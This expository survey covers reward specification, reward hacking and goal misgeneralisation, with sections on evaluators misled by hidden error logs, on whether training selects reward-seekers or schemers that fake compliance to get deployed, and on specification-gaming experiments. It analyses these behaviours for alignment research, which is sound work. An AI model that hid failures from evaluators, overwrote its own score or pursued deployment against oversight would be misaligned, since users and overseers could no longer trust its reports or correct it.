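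Potential-based shaping passes the test because it leaves the whole ranking unchanged. The corridor bonus of 0.25 for each forward step fails it, although walking to the goal remains optimal. An agent that paces for ever earns about 1.32 with the bonus and 0 without it. One that wastes ten steps and then walks to the goal earns about 0.55 with the bonus and 0.25 without it. Pacing therefore ranks above a late arrival when the bonus is added, which matters if training stops before the agent finds the direct route.

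The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however unlikely it is to arise in training. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable relative to a reward for everything that people value, partly because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. An agent learning to wash dishes would not be expected to find that policy. A disagreement is dangerous when training can find a policy with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the theorem does not show how common such disagreements are. A narrower guarantee may be enough in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy, and gives a case in which the proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to those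 two policies. In that case, if the proxy-optimal policy beats the reference policy under the proxy, it is at least as good under the true reward.

### Feedback as a choice among options

Instead of writing a proxy by hand, a developer can infer a reward function from what people do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used one formula for many types of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c* from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates every option into behaviour that a reward function r can score. The probability of the choice is then

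P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ_c exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over all options in C, and β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at 0 the person chooses at random, and with a very large β the person almost always chooses the best. The types of feedback differ in their options and in what those options stand for:

- In a comparison, the options are the two attempts on display.
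- In a demonstration, they are all the attempts that the person could have made.
- In a physical correction, they are all the ways in which the person could have pushed a robot. Each push stands for the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new position.
- With an off-switch, the options are to press it or to do nothing. Pressing it stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the rest of the planned path.

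Suppose a robot is about to carry a parcel across a carpet. Delivery is worth 1, and the robot considers it equally likely that crossing the carpet subtracts 2 or nothing from that value. The planned path is therefore worth either −1 or 1, and standing still is worth 0. The owner then presses the off-switch. With β at 1, the owner would do this with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, if the carpet matters, and 0.27 if it doesn't. The robot should now consider it 73% likely that the carpet matters. With β at 5, the figure would be over 99%.

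The options a person chooses from also determine what the choice can reveal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must get past a rug. If someone compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration can also show that the goal is good, because the person could have demonstrated a path that ended elsewhere. In their experiments, demonstrations were most informative early on, when the robot had little data about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for refining its estimate.

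Inference can go wrong if the algorithm is mistaken about which options the person was choosing between. An owner who switches the robot off because it's time to leave the house was not choosing between two ways of treating the carpet, but the algorithm would still count the event as evidence about how the owner wants the carpet treated.

### What unlimited feedback determines

Even with unlimited data, several reward functions can fit the feedback equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies these functions for the most common types of feedback. It assumes a finite environment and people who behave exactly as the learning algorithm supposes. In the table, a "noisy" judge follows the formula above, with a known β, and so makes more mistakes when two attempts are close in value. A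 noisy demonstrator takes slightly worse actions more often than much worse ones.

| Feedback | What unlimited data determine | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | The best actions in the states that the expert visits | How bad the other actions are, and most of the reward in states that the expert never visits |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | How much worse each action is than the best one | Shaping by a potential, the division of reward among an action's chance outcomes, and steps that nobody can reach |
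| Exact total scores for whole attempts | The total for every attempt | Shaping by a potential that is zero at the start, and steps that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | The differences between totals | Shaping by a potential that is equal at all starting states, and steps that nobody can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of whole attempts | The order of the totals | At least everything in the row above, and the scale of the rewards |
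| Noisy comparisons of partial attempts | The reward for every possible step | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

The third row bears on how often feedback should arrive. A total score doesn't determine how the reward divides among the steps, but the possible divisions vary only by differences in a potential, which don't affect the optimal policy. With unlimited data, scores given only at the end of each attempt are therefore enough to determine an optimal policy in the training environment. This agrees with Jia and colleagues' result that final scores are not fundamentally harder to learn from than step-by-step scores.

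Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much the attempts differ in value. With β at 1, people choose the better of two attempts 73% of the time if the totals differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. A judge who never errs would choose the better attempt every time in both cases. The size of the difference matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three attempts have values of 0, 1 and x. Their order is the same whether x is 1.5 or 3, but an even gamble between the first and third attempts is worth 0.75 if x is 1.5 and 1.5 if x is 3, so it is better than a certain 1 only when x is 3.

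The precision in the last row also depends on the judge, and it disappears if people confuse means and ends in the way Marklund and colleagues described.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

All these results assume that people see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of it, such as a user who reads an assistant's answer but not the web pages it used. In the paper's model, the evaluator uses what they see to form a belief about what happened in each attempt, then compares attempts by their expected return under that belief. The training algorithm treats these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything. If comparisons are unlimited and the events fully determine what the evaluator sees, the algorithm learns how good each attempt *looks*, and training favours the policy whose attempts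 look best on average.

The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one −2 and an untouched system 0, and the assistant succeeds half the time. The evaluator takes an empty log to mean that the assistant did nothing.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Install and show any errors | −0.5 | −0.5 |
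| Install and hide any errors | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Training on the evaluator's comparisons favours hiding errors, even though the user would be better off if the assistant did nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy makes its performance look better than it is. The term describes the effect on the evaluator, whether or not the assistant intends it.

In the other failure, *overjustification*, the policy gives up some true return to make a good impression. Suppose an assistant can do a job quietly, for a true return of 1, but the evaluator is only half convinced that the job got done and values it at 0.5. A long log would fully convince the evaluator, but the time spent reading it reduces the user's return by 0.2, so the true and apparent returns are both 0.8. Training favours the long log because its apparent return is higher, which leaves the user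 0.2 worse off than the quiet job would, even though nobody is misled.

Whenever training on appearances produces a policy worse than the truly optimal one, at least one of these failures is present. A policy's apparent return is its true return, plus the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its attempts, minus the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. So if a policy looks at least as good as the optimal one but is truly worse, it must cause more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal policy does.

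An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would not make these errors on average, since they would know how often an empty log hides a failure. A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could also correct for them. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons would then determine the true return of each attempt up to a constant and some remaining ambiguity. This ambiguity is zero in some settings but large enough in others to allow arbitrarily bad policies. For example, if an evaluator who sees an empty log always considers a hidden failure and an untouched system equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of the two outcomes' values. More comparisons of the same logs would not distinguish the two values, but access to the full system might. Experiments with human raters would have to measure how often real evaluators make such mistakes.

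### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Ambiguity in the reward does not matter if the same behaviour is optimal under every reward function that fits the feedback. Skalse and colleagues show that this is usually so when the developer wants an optimal policy for the same environment that the feedback came from. For instance, optimal demonstrations leave much of the reward undetermined, but an agent can still do well by choosing only actions that the expert would have chosen. Error-free comparisons are an exception among the main types of feedback, because they show which option is better but not by how much, and that may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance.

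This defence is weaker for a policy that is not quite optimal. Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank two mediocre ones differently, as happened with the corridor bonus. Skalse and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore want feedback that determines the ranking of all policies.

It also applies only to the original environment. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so those levels were consistent with any reward for reaching the end without the coin. This had no consequences until someone moved the coin.

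A new environment can distinguish reward functions even if it contains no new places or events. Suppose the hospital cart from earlier takes a lift that stops at the laboratory floor nine times in ten and at the pharmacy floor otherwise. One reward function gives 1 for arriving at the laboratory and 0 for the pharmacy. Another gives 0 for the laboratory and 9 for the pharmacy. Taking the lift is worth 0.9 on average under both, so demonstrations of an expert using this lift cannot distinguish them. In a hospital where the lift always stops at the laboratory floor, the ride is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. If the new hospital's lift mostly stops at the pharmacy floor instead, the second strongly favours taking it.

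Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to, as they do for the cart. If an action's chances of leading to different outcomes change between the two environments, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can assign that action any average reward in the new environment.

Comparisons of attempts do better in this example. A person who compares a ride that ended at the laboratory with one that ended at the pharmacy directly shows which is better, regardless of how likely each was. The main thing such comparisons leave undetermined is the reward for steps that no attempt in the training environment could reach. A developer can reduce this ambiguity too, by constructing situations that the system would never reach in training and asking people to compare what could happen next. For CoinRun, that would mean showing a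 level with the coin on the left. Feedback from several environments helps for the same reason. Combining different types of feedback from a single environment often helps less, because most of them leave similar things undetermined.

Both measures require the developer to anticipate the relevant difference. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the states a system can reach in the new environment are very unlike those it could reach in training, the learned reward function there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

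## Arguments about which motivations training selects

When feedback fits several goals, the way training works may still make some of them more likely than others. Most of the dispute is about whether a system trained on rewards will end up pursuing the reward itself. It is seldom possible to tell from behaviour in training, because doing the task is usually how the system earns the reward. The difference matters when the system can get the reward without doing the task, for example when a coding agent could edit the file that stores its score.

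### Whether systems pursue their reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that training with reward usually does not produce reward optimisers, which he defines as systems that reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does so, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and its arm, so the update strengthens computations like "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". Computations about the button played no part in the action, so the update does not strengthen them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will know that pressing the button would change its future behaviour, but training has given it no tendency to act on that knowledge.

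Turner disputes the common reply that training selects for systems that earn high reward, and so for systems that pursue it. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, selecting for reward also selects for binning rubbish. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but did not produce animals that pursue this above all else. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the reward-maximising policy, but Turner thinks their conditions fail in practice. For example, they require the agent to try every available action, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself. A robot that already pursues clean streets may also avoid pressing its reward button, since pressing it would make the robot less inclined to clean in future.

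In the discussion below Turner's essay, Paul Christiano objected that a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded should outperform one of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent would come to favour the reward-seeking policy. Steve Byrnes replied that the two policies behave alike early in training, so a system might learn to pursue the task first and then avoid experiences that would change this. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this reply works best when reward and task agree almost perfectly until the system seizes control of the reward. With human ratings, a system can nearly always score a little higher by predicting what the rater will like. Reward-seeking then has an advantage even on ordinary tasks, where the system has no warning of experiences to avoid. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that regularisation (a pressure in training towards some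 parameter settings, often simpler ones) could outweigh a small difference in reward.

Reward-seeking has little advantage over doing the task when feedback comes from an exact check of a well-defined task, but it has a small, steady advantage when feedback comes from a fallible rater. Asking the same rater more often would give that advantage more chances to affect training.

Whether a system learns to seek reward also depends on the training algorithm. Turner restricts his claim to policy-gradient methods. The essayist Gwern countered that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* responded to their exchange by asking for proofs or experiments. Some systems are designed to seek reward. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and how much reward will follow, then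 searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. Policy-gradient training does not build such a search into a language model, and whether the model develops one is an open question.

In 2022 Turner argued that a system would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. He did not consider training that starts from a language model. He has since withdrawn the argument, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so updates could strengthen reasoning about it from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser unless developers set out to make one.

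### Goals tied to the feedback mechanism

As a rule of thumb, Ngo and colleagues suggest that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. This applies equally to intended and unintended goals. If raters hold false beliefs, "convince the rater" will correlate with reward more consistently than "tell the truth". A goal can also correlate with reward because it concerns the equipment that delivers the reward, such as the goal of maximising the number that the supervisor records. Following Cohen and colleagues (2022), they call such goals *feedback-mechanism-related*.

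These goals can arise even when the scoring is accurate. Suppose a supervisor judges every answer correctly and types the score into a computer. "Give correct answers" and "get a high number typed in" fit all the scores equally well, and a more accurate supervisor would reinforce both. The two goals lead to different behaviour once the system can type in its own score. A developer could let the system do this in training and penalise it for doing so, but "get a high number recorded in whatever record the developers use for training" would fit those penalties too.

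It is less certain that a policy would learn such a goal than that it could. Ngo and colleagues suggest that exploiting flaws in the feedback could strengthen a general habit of reasoning about how the feedback works. That would be one explanation for why cheating on tests has spread to other behavior in experiments. Turner's objection still applies to a policy that never reasons about the feedback.

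Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, is more pessimistic about reward functions that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, which he calls *behaviourist*. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying. If undetected lies sometimes help a system earn reward, training reinforces them, and Byrnes expects the system to generalise to concealing much worse behaviour. His argument mainly concerns a hypothetical AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, but he extends it to future language models if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

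On this view, training that continually adjusts a system's motives to match the reward also fits them to the reward's errors, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. If developers stop the updates early, the motives may extend to new situations in ways that nobody wanted, which he calls under-sculpting. He has no full solution, but suggests updating some motives only under particular conditions. On his account of the brain, people learn compassion in the presence of others, and this learning pauses when nobody is there, so they don't gradually learn that harming absent friends is fine, even though it brings no visible penalty.

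### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, which compares motives by their effect on their own survival in training. It treats a network as containing *cognitive patterns*, pieces of computation that influence its actions. A causal graph then links those actions to their consequences, including the consequence that the pattern itself still has influence when the system is deployed. For a coding model that can pass weak tests by writing the expected outputs into its program, one path through the graph might be:

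write in the expected outputs → tests pass → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern has influence in deployment → long-term effects on the world

According to the model, training favours patterns whose actions cause those patterns to be selected, meaning strengthened and kept. These patterns can pursue outcomes at different points on the causal path that runs from their actions, through selection, to its consequences. A *kludge* is a mixture of drives for outcomes early on the path, such as passing tests or flattering users, which together produce high-scoring behaviour. A *fitness-seeker* pursues selection itself or something just before it, such as reward. A *schemer* pursues something beyond selection, such as long-term power, and earns reward because reward leads to deployment.

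| Motive | Why the model passes the tests in training | What it would do if it could overwrite its score |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Passing tests is one of its learned drives | Depends on which drives the situation triggers |
| Reward-seeking | Passing tests earns reward | Overwrite it |
| Scheming | High scores help it get deployed | Refrain if discovery would prevent deployment |

The best-scoring behaviour in training is the same in every row. More attempts scored by the same tests will move the behaviour closer to that optimum, but they won't distinguish between the motives that could produce it. A developer who sees a model cheat on tests therefore can't conclude that it seeks reward. The distinction matters because a model with a narrow habit of hard-coding expected outputs is unlikely to carry out an unfamiliar plan to take control of its scoring, whereas a capable reward-seeker would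 have a reason to.

Which motive emerges then depends on *priors*, the model's term for everything apart from reward that makes a pattern more or less likely. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 extension of the model by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge of narrower motives, because training can strengthen it on every task. Schemers share this advantage, but they also need to reason that reward is worth pursuing only while it serves their long-term goal. This reasoning never changes what they do in training, so it might atrophy and leave a fitness-seeker behind.

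Neither consideration is strong. Redwood Research calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that an undesired behaviour is allowed. This could let a well-intentioned model score almost as well as one that seeks reward, because an obedient model would then use the same exploits.

The behavioural selection model also omits influences that may matter more than selection and whose effects need not show up in training scores. Mallen has since acknowledged that it leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, and he thinks this reflection might be the main cause of those motives. He also expects motives to change during deployment if AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture shapes human motives that evolution did not select.

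### Seeking reward for an episode or for an action

Redwood Research divides fitness-seekers by what they pursue. Some seek reward on the episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Others seek the return on their current action, the quantity that basic policy-gradient training uses to strengthen that action. If a language model gets a single undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, every action's return equals the episode's reward, so outcome feedback gives no reason to expect one motive over the other.

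An agent that seeks the total reward for an episode and one that seeks the credit for each action will act differently when training credits an action in a way that conflicts with the rest of the episode. Giving rewards at several steps is not enough to cause this, because each action's credit still includes later rewards. Suppose an agent writes a plan and then a program. A long plan earns 0.9 from an overseer and leads to a program that scores 0.5, while a short plan earns 0.6 and leads to a program that scores 0.9. The short plan gives the higher total, 1.5 against 1.4. But if training reinforces the planning step using only the overseer's score, an agent that seeks the credit for each action will write the long plan.

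Developers can deliberately make the return on an action differ from the reward on the episode. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an overseer's approval of each action contributes to that action's return, and the overseer can consider the action's long-run effects. Redwood Research argues that this favours seeking return on the action over seeking reward on the episode, though it could also produce a kludge of different motivations. An agent that seeks return on the action might be safer, because a single action is unlikely to be enough to carry out a harmful long-term plan. A gap can also arise by accident between an action's return and how much training reinforces the action. Many algorithms limit how far one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%, so returns above a certain level have no additional effect. A pattern that leads the AI to take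 large risks for such returns would be strengthened less than one that leads it to seek whatever strengthens the pattern most.

A system that seeks reward on the episode could do more harm when episodes are longer. A system rewarded after building one small piece of software has little time to gain control of anything, but one that treats months of deployment as a single episode could have time to carry out long and drastic strategies.

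A third kind of fitness-seeker pursues influence in deployment, even if that means less reward now. Redwood Research expects this motive to become more likely if developers train against the signs of reward-seeking. For example, developers might honestly offer a system control of its reward in a sealed environment. A system that seeks reward on the episode would, in theory, accept if it believed the offer, and so reveal its motive. One that seeks influence in deployment would decline. Penalising systems that accept could therefore leave systems that decline because they want that influence, or that have learned not to believe the offer. Ngo and colleagues argue more generally that penalties discourage the misbehaviour that supervisors catch but can encourage subtler kinds.

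### A toy model of task variety

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of this argument into equations. Researchers had already seen models in training reason about how to earn reward, and the essay asks when such reasoning should spread. It sorts attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, so that the average reward is

R = ps + (1 − p)l

where p is the share of attempts with such reasoning, s their average reward (the reward-seeking skill) and l the average reward of the others (the local skill). All three lie between 0 and 1, and each depends through an S-shaped function on an underlying quantity: x for p, y for s and z for l. If training follows the gradient of R, then for a single task

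dx/dt = a · p(1 − p)(s − l)
dy/dt = b · p · s(1 − s)
dz/dt = c · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The constants a, b and c are *learnabilities*, which set how fast each quantity can change. The system reasons about reward more and more often as long as doing so earns more than the alternative. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the system uses it, and either skill could eventually reach a perfect score. On a single task, reward-seeking can win because it works better at the start or because the skill it relies on improves faster.

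When a system trains on N similar tasks, learning on one also helps on the others. If a fraction k of each update transfers to each of the other tasks, the corresponding learnability is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)k. The value of k can differ across the three quantities, and the result depends mainly on those differences.

Suppose attempts that involve reasoning about the grader initially earn 0.5 and other attempts 0.2, that a equals c, and, for simplicity, that the reward-seeking skill stays at 0.5. If the habit of reasoning about the grader transfers fully between tasks and local skill does not transfer at all, a model that starts with the habit in 1% of attempts needs about 90 tasks for the habit to be able to reach half of all attempts before the local skill catches up. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 900. *Physics of RL* found a similar relationship in simulations, where plotting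 the number of tasks needed against the initial share on logarithmic axes gave nearly a straight line. The pattern persisted when the tasks differed in difficulty and transfer depended on how similar they were.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers between tasks better than local skill does. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reward-seeking, probably transfers well too. In the example above, if local skill transfers as well as the habit, the number of tasks makes no difference. The essay also assumes that improvements in local skill don't help attempts that involve reasoning about reward. This is unrealistic, since a model that thinks about its grader still has to write the program. Relaxing this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely.

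Turner had already conceded that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, while strengthening each task-specific computation only in its own setting. But he added that such a curriculum selects equally for doing the tasks. Ngo and colleagues expect wider training to reduce accidental correlations, such as the one between reward and the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. Both effects could occur together, with variety removing goals that fit only a few tasks and leaving those that fit nearly all of them. The remaining goals would include following instructions, seeking reward, and acquiring resources, because many tasks require resources.

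### Toy models of early advantage

The research group Geodesic studied how a system's initial tendencies affect the outcome of training. In its model, a policy chooses among a few actions, and action i has a parameter θᵢ, a probability πᵢ proportional to exp(θᵢ) and a reward rᵢ. The gradient of the average reward r̄ gives

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

An action therefore gains probability faster if its reward is further above average and if it is already common. If actions A and B have the same reward r, and r̄ is the average reward, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes at the rate (π_A − π_B)(r − r̄). As long as some worse action remains, this rate is positive whenever A is more common than B, so A's lead keeps growing.

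For example, suppose A and B each earn a reward of 1, while every other attempt fails and earns 0. A policy starts with A at 6%, B at 4% and failure at 90%. By the time training has reduced failures to 1%, A accounts for about 92% of the successful attempts, up from 60%, even though A and B always earned the same reward.

Chance can create the initial lead because real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic simulated this with A and B equally likely at the start, different runs ended with very different mixtures. Smaller groups of attempts and larger updates made the final mixtures vary more.

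A strategy that starts out more common can temporarily hide one that earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts solve 80% of tasks and earn 0.8 on average, while a hack always earns 1. Suppose a policy starts with 9% honest attempts and 1% hacks. At first, the gradient for the honest strategy is about seven times as large as the gradient for the hack, so honest attempts spread first. Once failures have almost disappeared, the average reward is about 0.8. Only hacks still earn more than that, so with enough further training they become the main strategy. The early lead of honest attempts therefore only delays this hack, and how long developers train affects which behaviour they see.

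A model's initial motives could have lasting effects when the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Geodesic applied the same equations to two patterns of motives that both complete the task in training, but one of which fails in new situations. Whichever pattern is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training scores are the same either way. Geodesic concludes that developers should pay attention to a model's motives before reinforcement learning begins. A schemer that sometimes misbehaves during training may be an exception. It would earn slightly less reward on average, so an honest motive could overtake it from a smaller initial share.

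### Predictions and tests

These accounts make different predictions about how changes in training would affect motivations. Some entries below follow from an account, but its proponents have not stated them explicitly.

| Account | Rarer rewards | Longer episodes | More varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | The few successes determine which computations get stronger | Each reward strengthens more incidental steps | Thoughts about reward and about the tasks both get stronger |
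| Ngo and colleagues | Fewer chances to rule out unintended goals | Goals that extend over long periods become likelier | Fewer accidental goals, but goals tied to the feedback mechanism remain |
| Byrnes | Motives fit the reward's errors less closely, but may extend wrongly to new situations | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| Redwood Research | A single final reward doesn't separate seeking reward on the episode from seeking return on the action | Reward-seekers have more room for drastic plans | General goals gain on kludges |
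| *Physics of RL* | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | More reward-seeking, if it helps and transfers better than local skill |
| Geodesic | Early luck matters more | No specific prediction | Not modelled |

The prediction that rare successes entrench existing strategies has the most experimental support. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that had to learn when to switch actions after a rule changed. When switches were 1 in 23 decisions in the earlier training data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the reward gap between the starting model and the optimal policy. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning instead strengthened the model's existing preference and left the model worse off than before.

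*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Its few successes came from a handful of problems, and training reinforced these until the model, given several tries at a problem, was less likely to solve it than before training. Adding successful attempts that the model had produced with hints let it learn new solutions. Both experiments measured which solutions a model could find, not its motives, but they support a step in both Turner's and Geodesic's arguments, that training builds on whatever the system already does.

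In one run of the first of these experiments, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points for a rule on which the model had never tried the switch during reinforcement learning. A general habit can thus spread to situations where training never rewarded it, as *Physics of RL* assumes for reasoning about reward. It is unknown whether reasoning about reward spreads further than ordinary skills. The essay proposes testing this by training language models to reason about reward more or less often, then checking whether a smaller initial share of such reasoning is enough when the tasks are more varied. The predictions about longer episodes and about rewards for single actions are also untested.

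Geodesic cites one direct test on motives themselves, by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026). They trained models on mixtures of example transcripts, so that each model started with several patterns that led to different behaviour outside training. Reinforcement learning then changed the mixture much as the toy model predicts. Because the researchers planted these patterns, the result shows that an initial mixture can determine how a model generalises, but not which mixtures ordinary pre-training produces.

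## Experiments on small agents in games and mazes

Some of the earliest evidence from small agents came from accidents in which an agent rewarded for making progress learned to do something else.

### Rewards for progress that led agents in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. An agent that begins by steering at random would hardly ever reach a distant goal, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle near its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. With a potential-based reward, the penalty for riding away would have cancelled the reward for riding towards the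 goal. Circling also made balancing easier, because a bicycle in a steady turn is stable.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet the agent's average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

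Both cases appear in a public catalogue of specification gaming compiled by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind. In another entry, a robot arm that had to slide a block to a particular position on a table moved the table instead.

Such a catalogue proves that these failures can happen and helps developers recognise them. It can't show how common they are or whether frequent rewards cause more of them, because nobody counts the agents that behaved as intended. For example, a catalogue might hold 30 cases with frequent rewards and 10 with a single final reward. If researchers had trained 3,000 agents on frequent rewards and 500 on final ones, the failure rates would be 1% and 2%, so final rewards would be riskier despite having fewer entries. People are also more likely to report a dramatic failure, such as a burning speedboat, than an agent that never found its reward and learned nothing,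 which is how training on rare rewards often fails.

### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied specification gaming under controlled conditions. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments, trained agents on the proxies and measured how well the agents scored on the true reward.

They sorted the flaws into three types, using traffic control as an example. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low emissions. A proxy with the wrong weights includes both but gives emissions too little weight. A proxy with the wrong ontology uses the wrong quantity to measure the right idea, such as average car speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity in too few places, such as on motorways but not on local streets.

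More capable agents, such as those with larger networks or longer training, often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Sometimes the true reward dropped abruptly as capability increased. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars and was rewarded for a higher average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into the motorway traffic, but larger ones held them back on the slip road. This kept the motorway moving fast but made the average commute much longer.

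A developer who tests a reward on a small agent may therefore miss a flaw that a larger agent would exploit. Likewise, even if a dense reward and a sparse one lead to the same behaviour in a weak agent, a stronger agent might find a loophole in one of them. Pan and colleagues did not test this, since their nine flaws concern what the reward measures rather than how often it arrives.

### Dense and sparse rewards for children

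In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment on reward frequency for both children and reinforcement-learning agents. They planned to have 60 children aged four to six steer through a three-dimensional maze on a screen with a custom controller. In the dense condition, a trail of apples led to the goal. The apples then disappeared, and the child had to find the goal again in the same place. Finally, the child had to find it with the main route blocked.

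Kosoy and colleagues expected the apples to affect children and agents the same way. Both would follow the trail, and once the apples were gone, they would find the goal faster because they could repeat the route. But they would take longer if the route was blocked, because they had explored less of the maze. Some agents might never find the goal.

For this experiment, the paper reports results only for the children, and data collection was still under way. The children explored less when there were apples, as expected, but the researchers were surprised that this did not make them slower when the route was blocked. Without agent results, the paper offers no evidence that agents do worse than children after dense rewards.

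The comparison also changed more than reward frequency. According to the appendix, children in the sparse condition first explored a maze with no goal, so they were exploring freely rather than working for a rare reward. In a separate experiment, also preliminary, the children who explored most on their own covered up to 71% of the maze and later needed about 66 steps to find a goal, while those who explored least covered about 22% and needed about 95 steps. In that experiment too, how much the children had explored did not predict how they did on a blocked route.

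These tests measured what the children knew about the maze. The experimenters told them what to look for, so the tests could not show whether the apples had changed what the children wanted. To test that, one could lay a trail of apples leading away from the goal and see whether the child followed the trail or went to the goal.

### Correct rewards that fit several goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on rewards that were accurate but fit more than one goal. In one of their experiments, which used the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. The agent had to get past obstacles and enemies, and it received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a route.

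When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. To find out whether the agent was ignoring the coin completely, they worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. The trained agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin had some influence on where the agent went.

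The researchers then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Changing just 2% of levels made agents go for the coin far more reliably, and changing more levels helped further. The reward was the same in every level, and no agent received it more often within an episode. The only difference was that some episodes now provided evidence about whether the reward depended on the coin or on the end of the level.

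Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment in mazes. They rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They trained other mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The mice got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Some variety in training is therefore not enough to teach the intended goal if the unintended goal still works well across that variety.

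In another maze, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would call this goal misgeneralisation, but one who wanted it to seek yellow things would not. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because both designers would have given the same reward in training.

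In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

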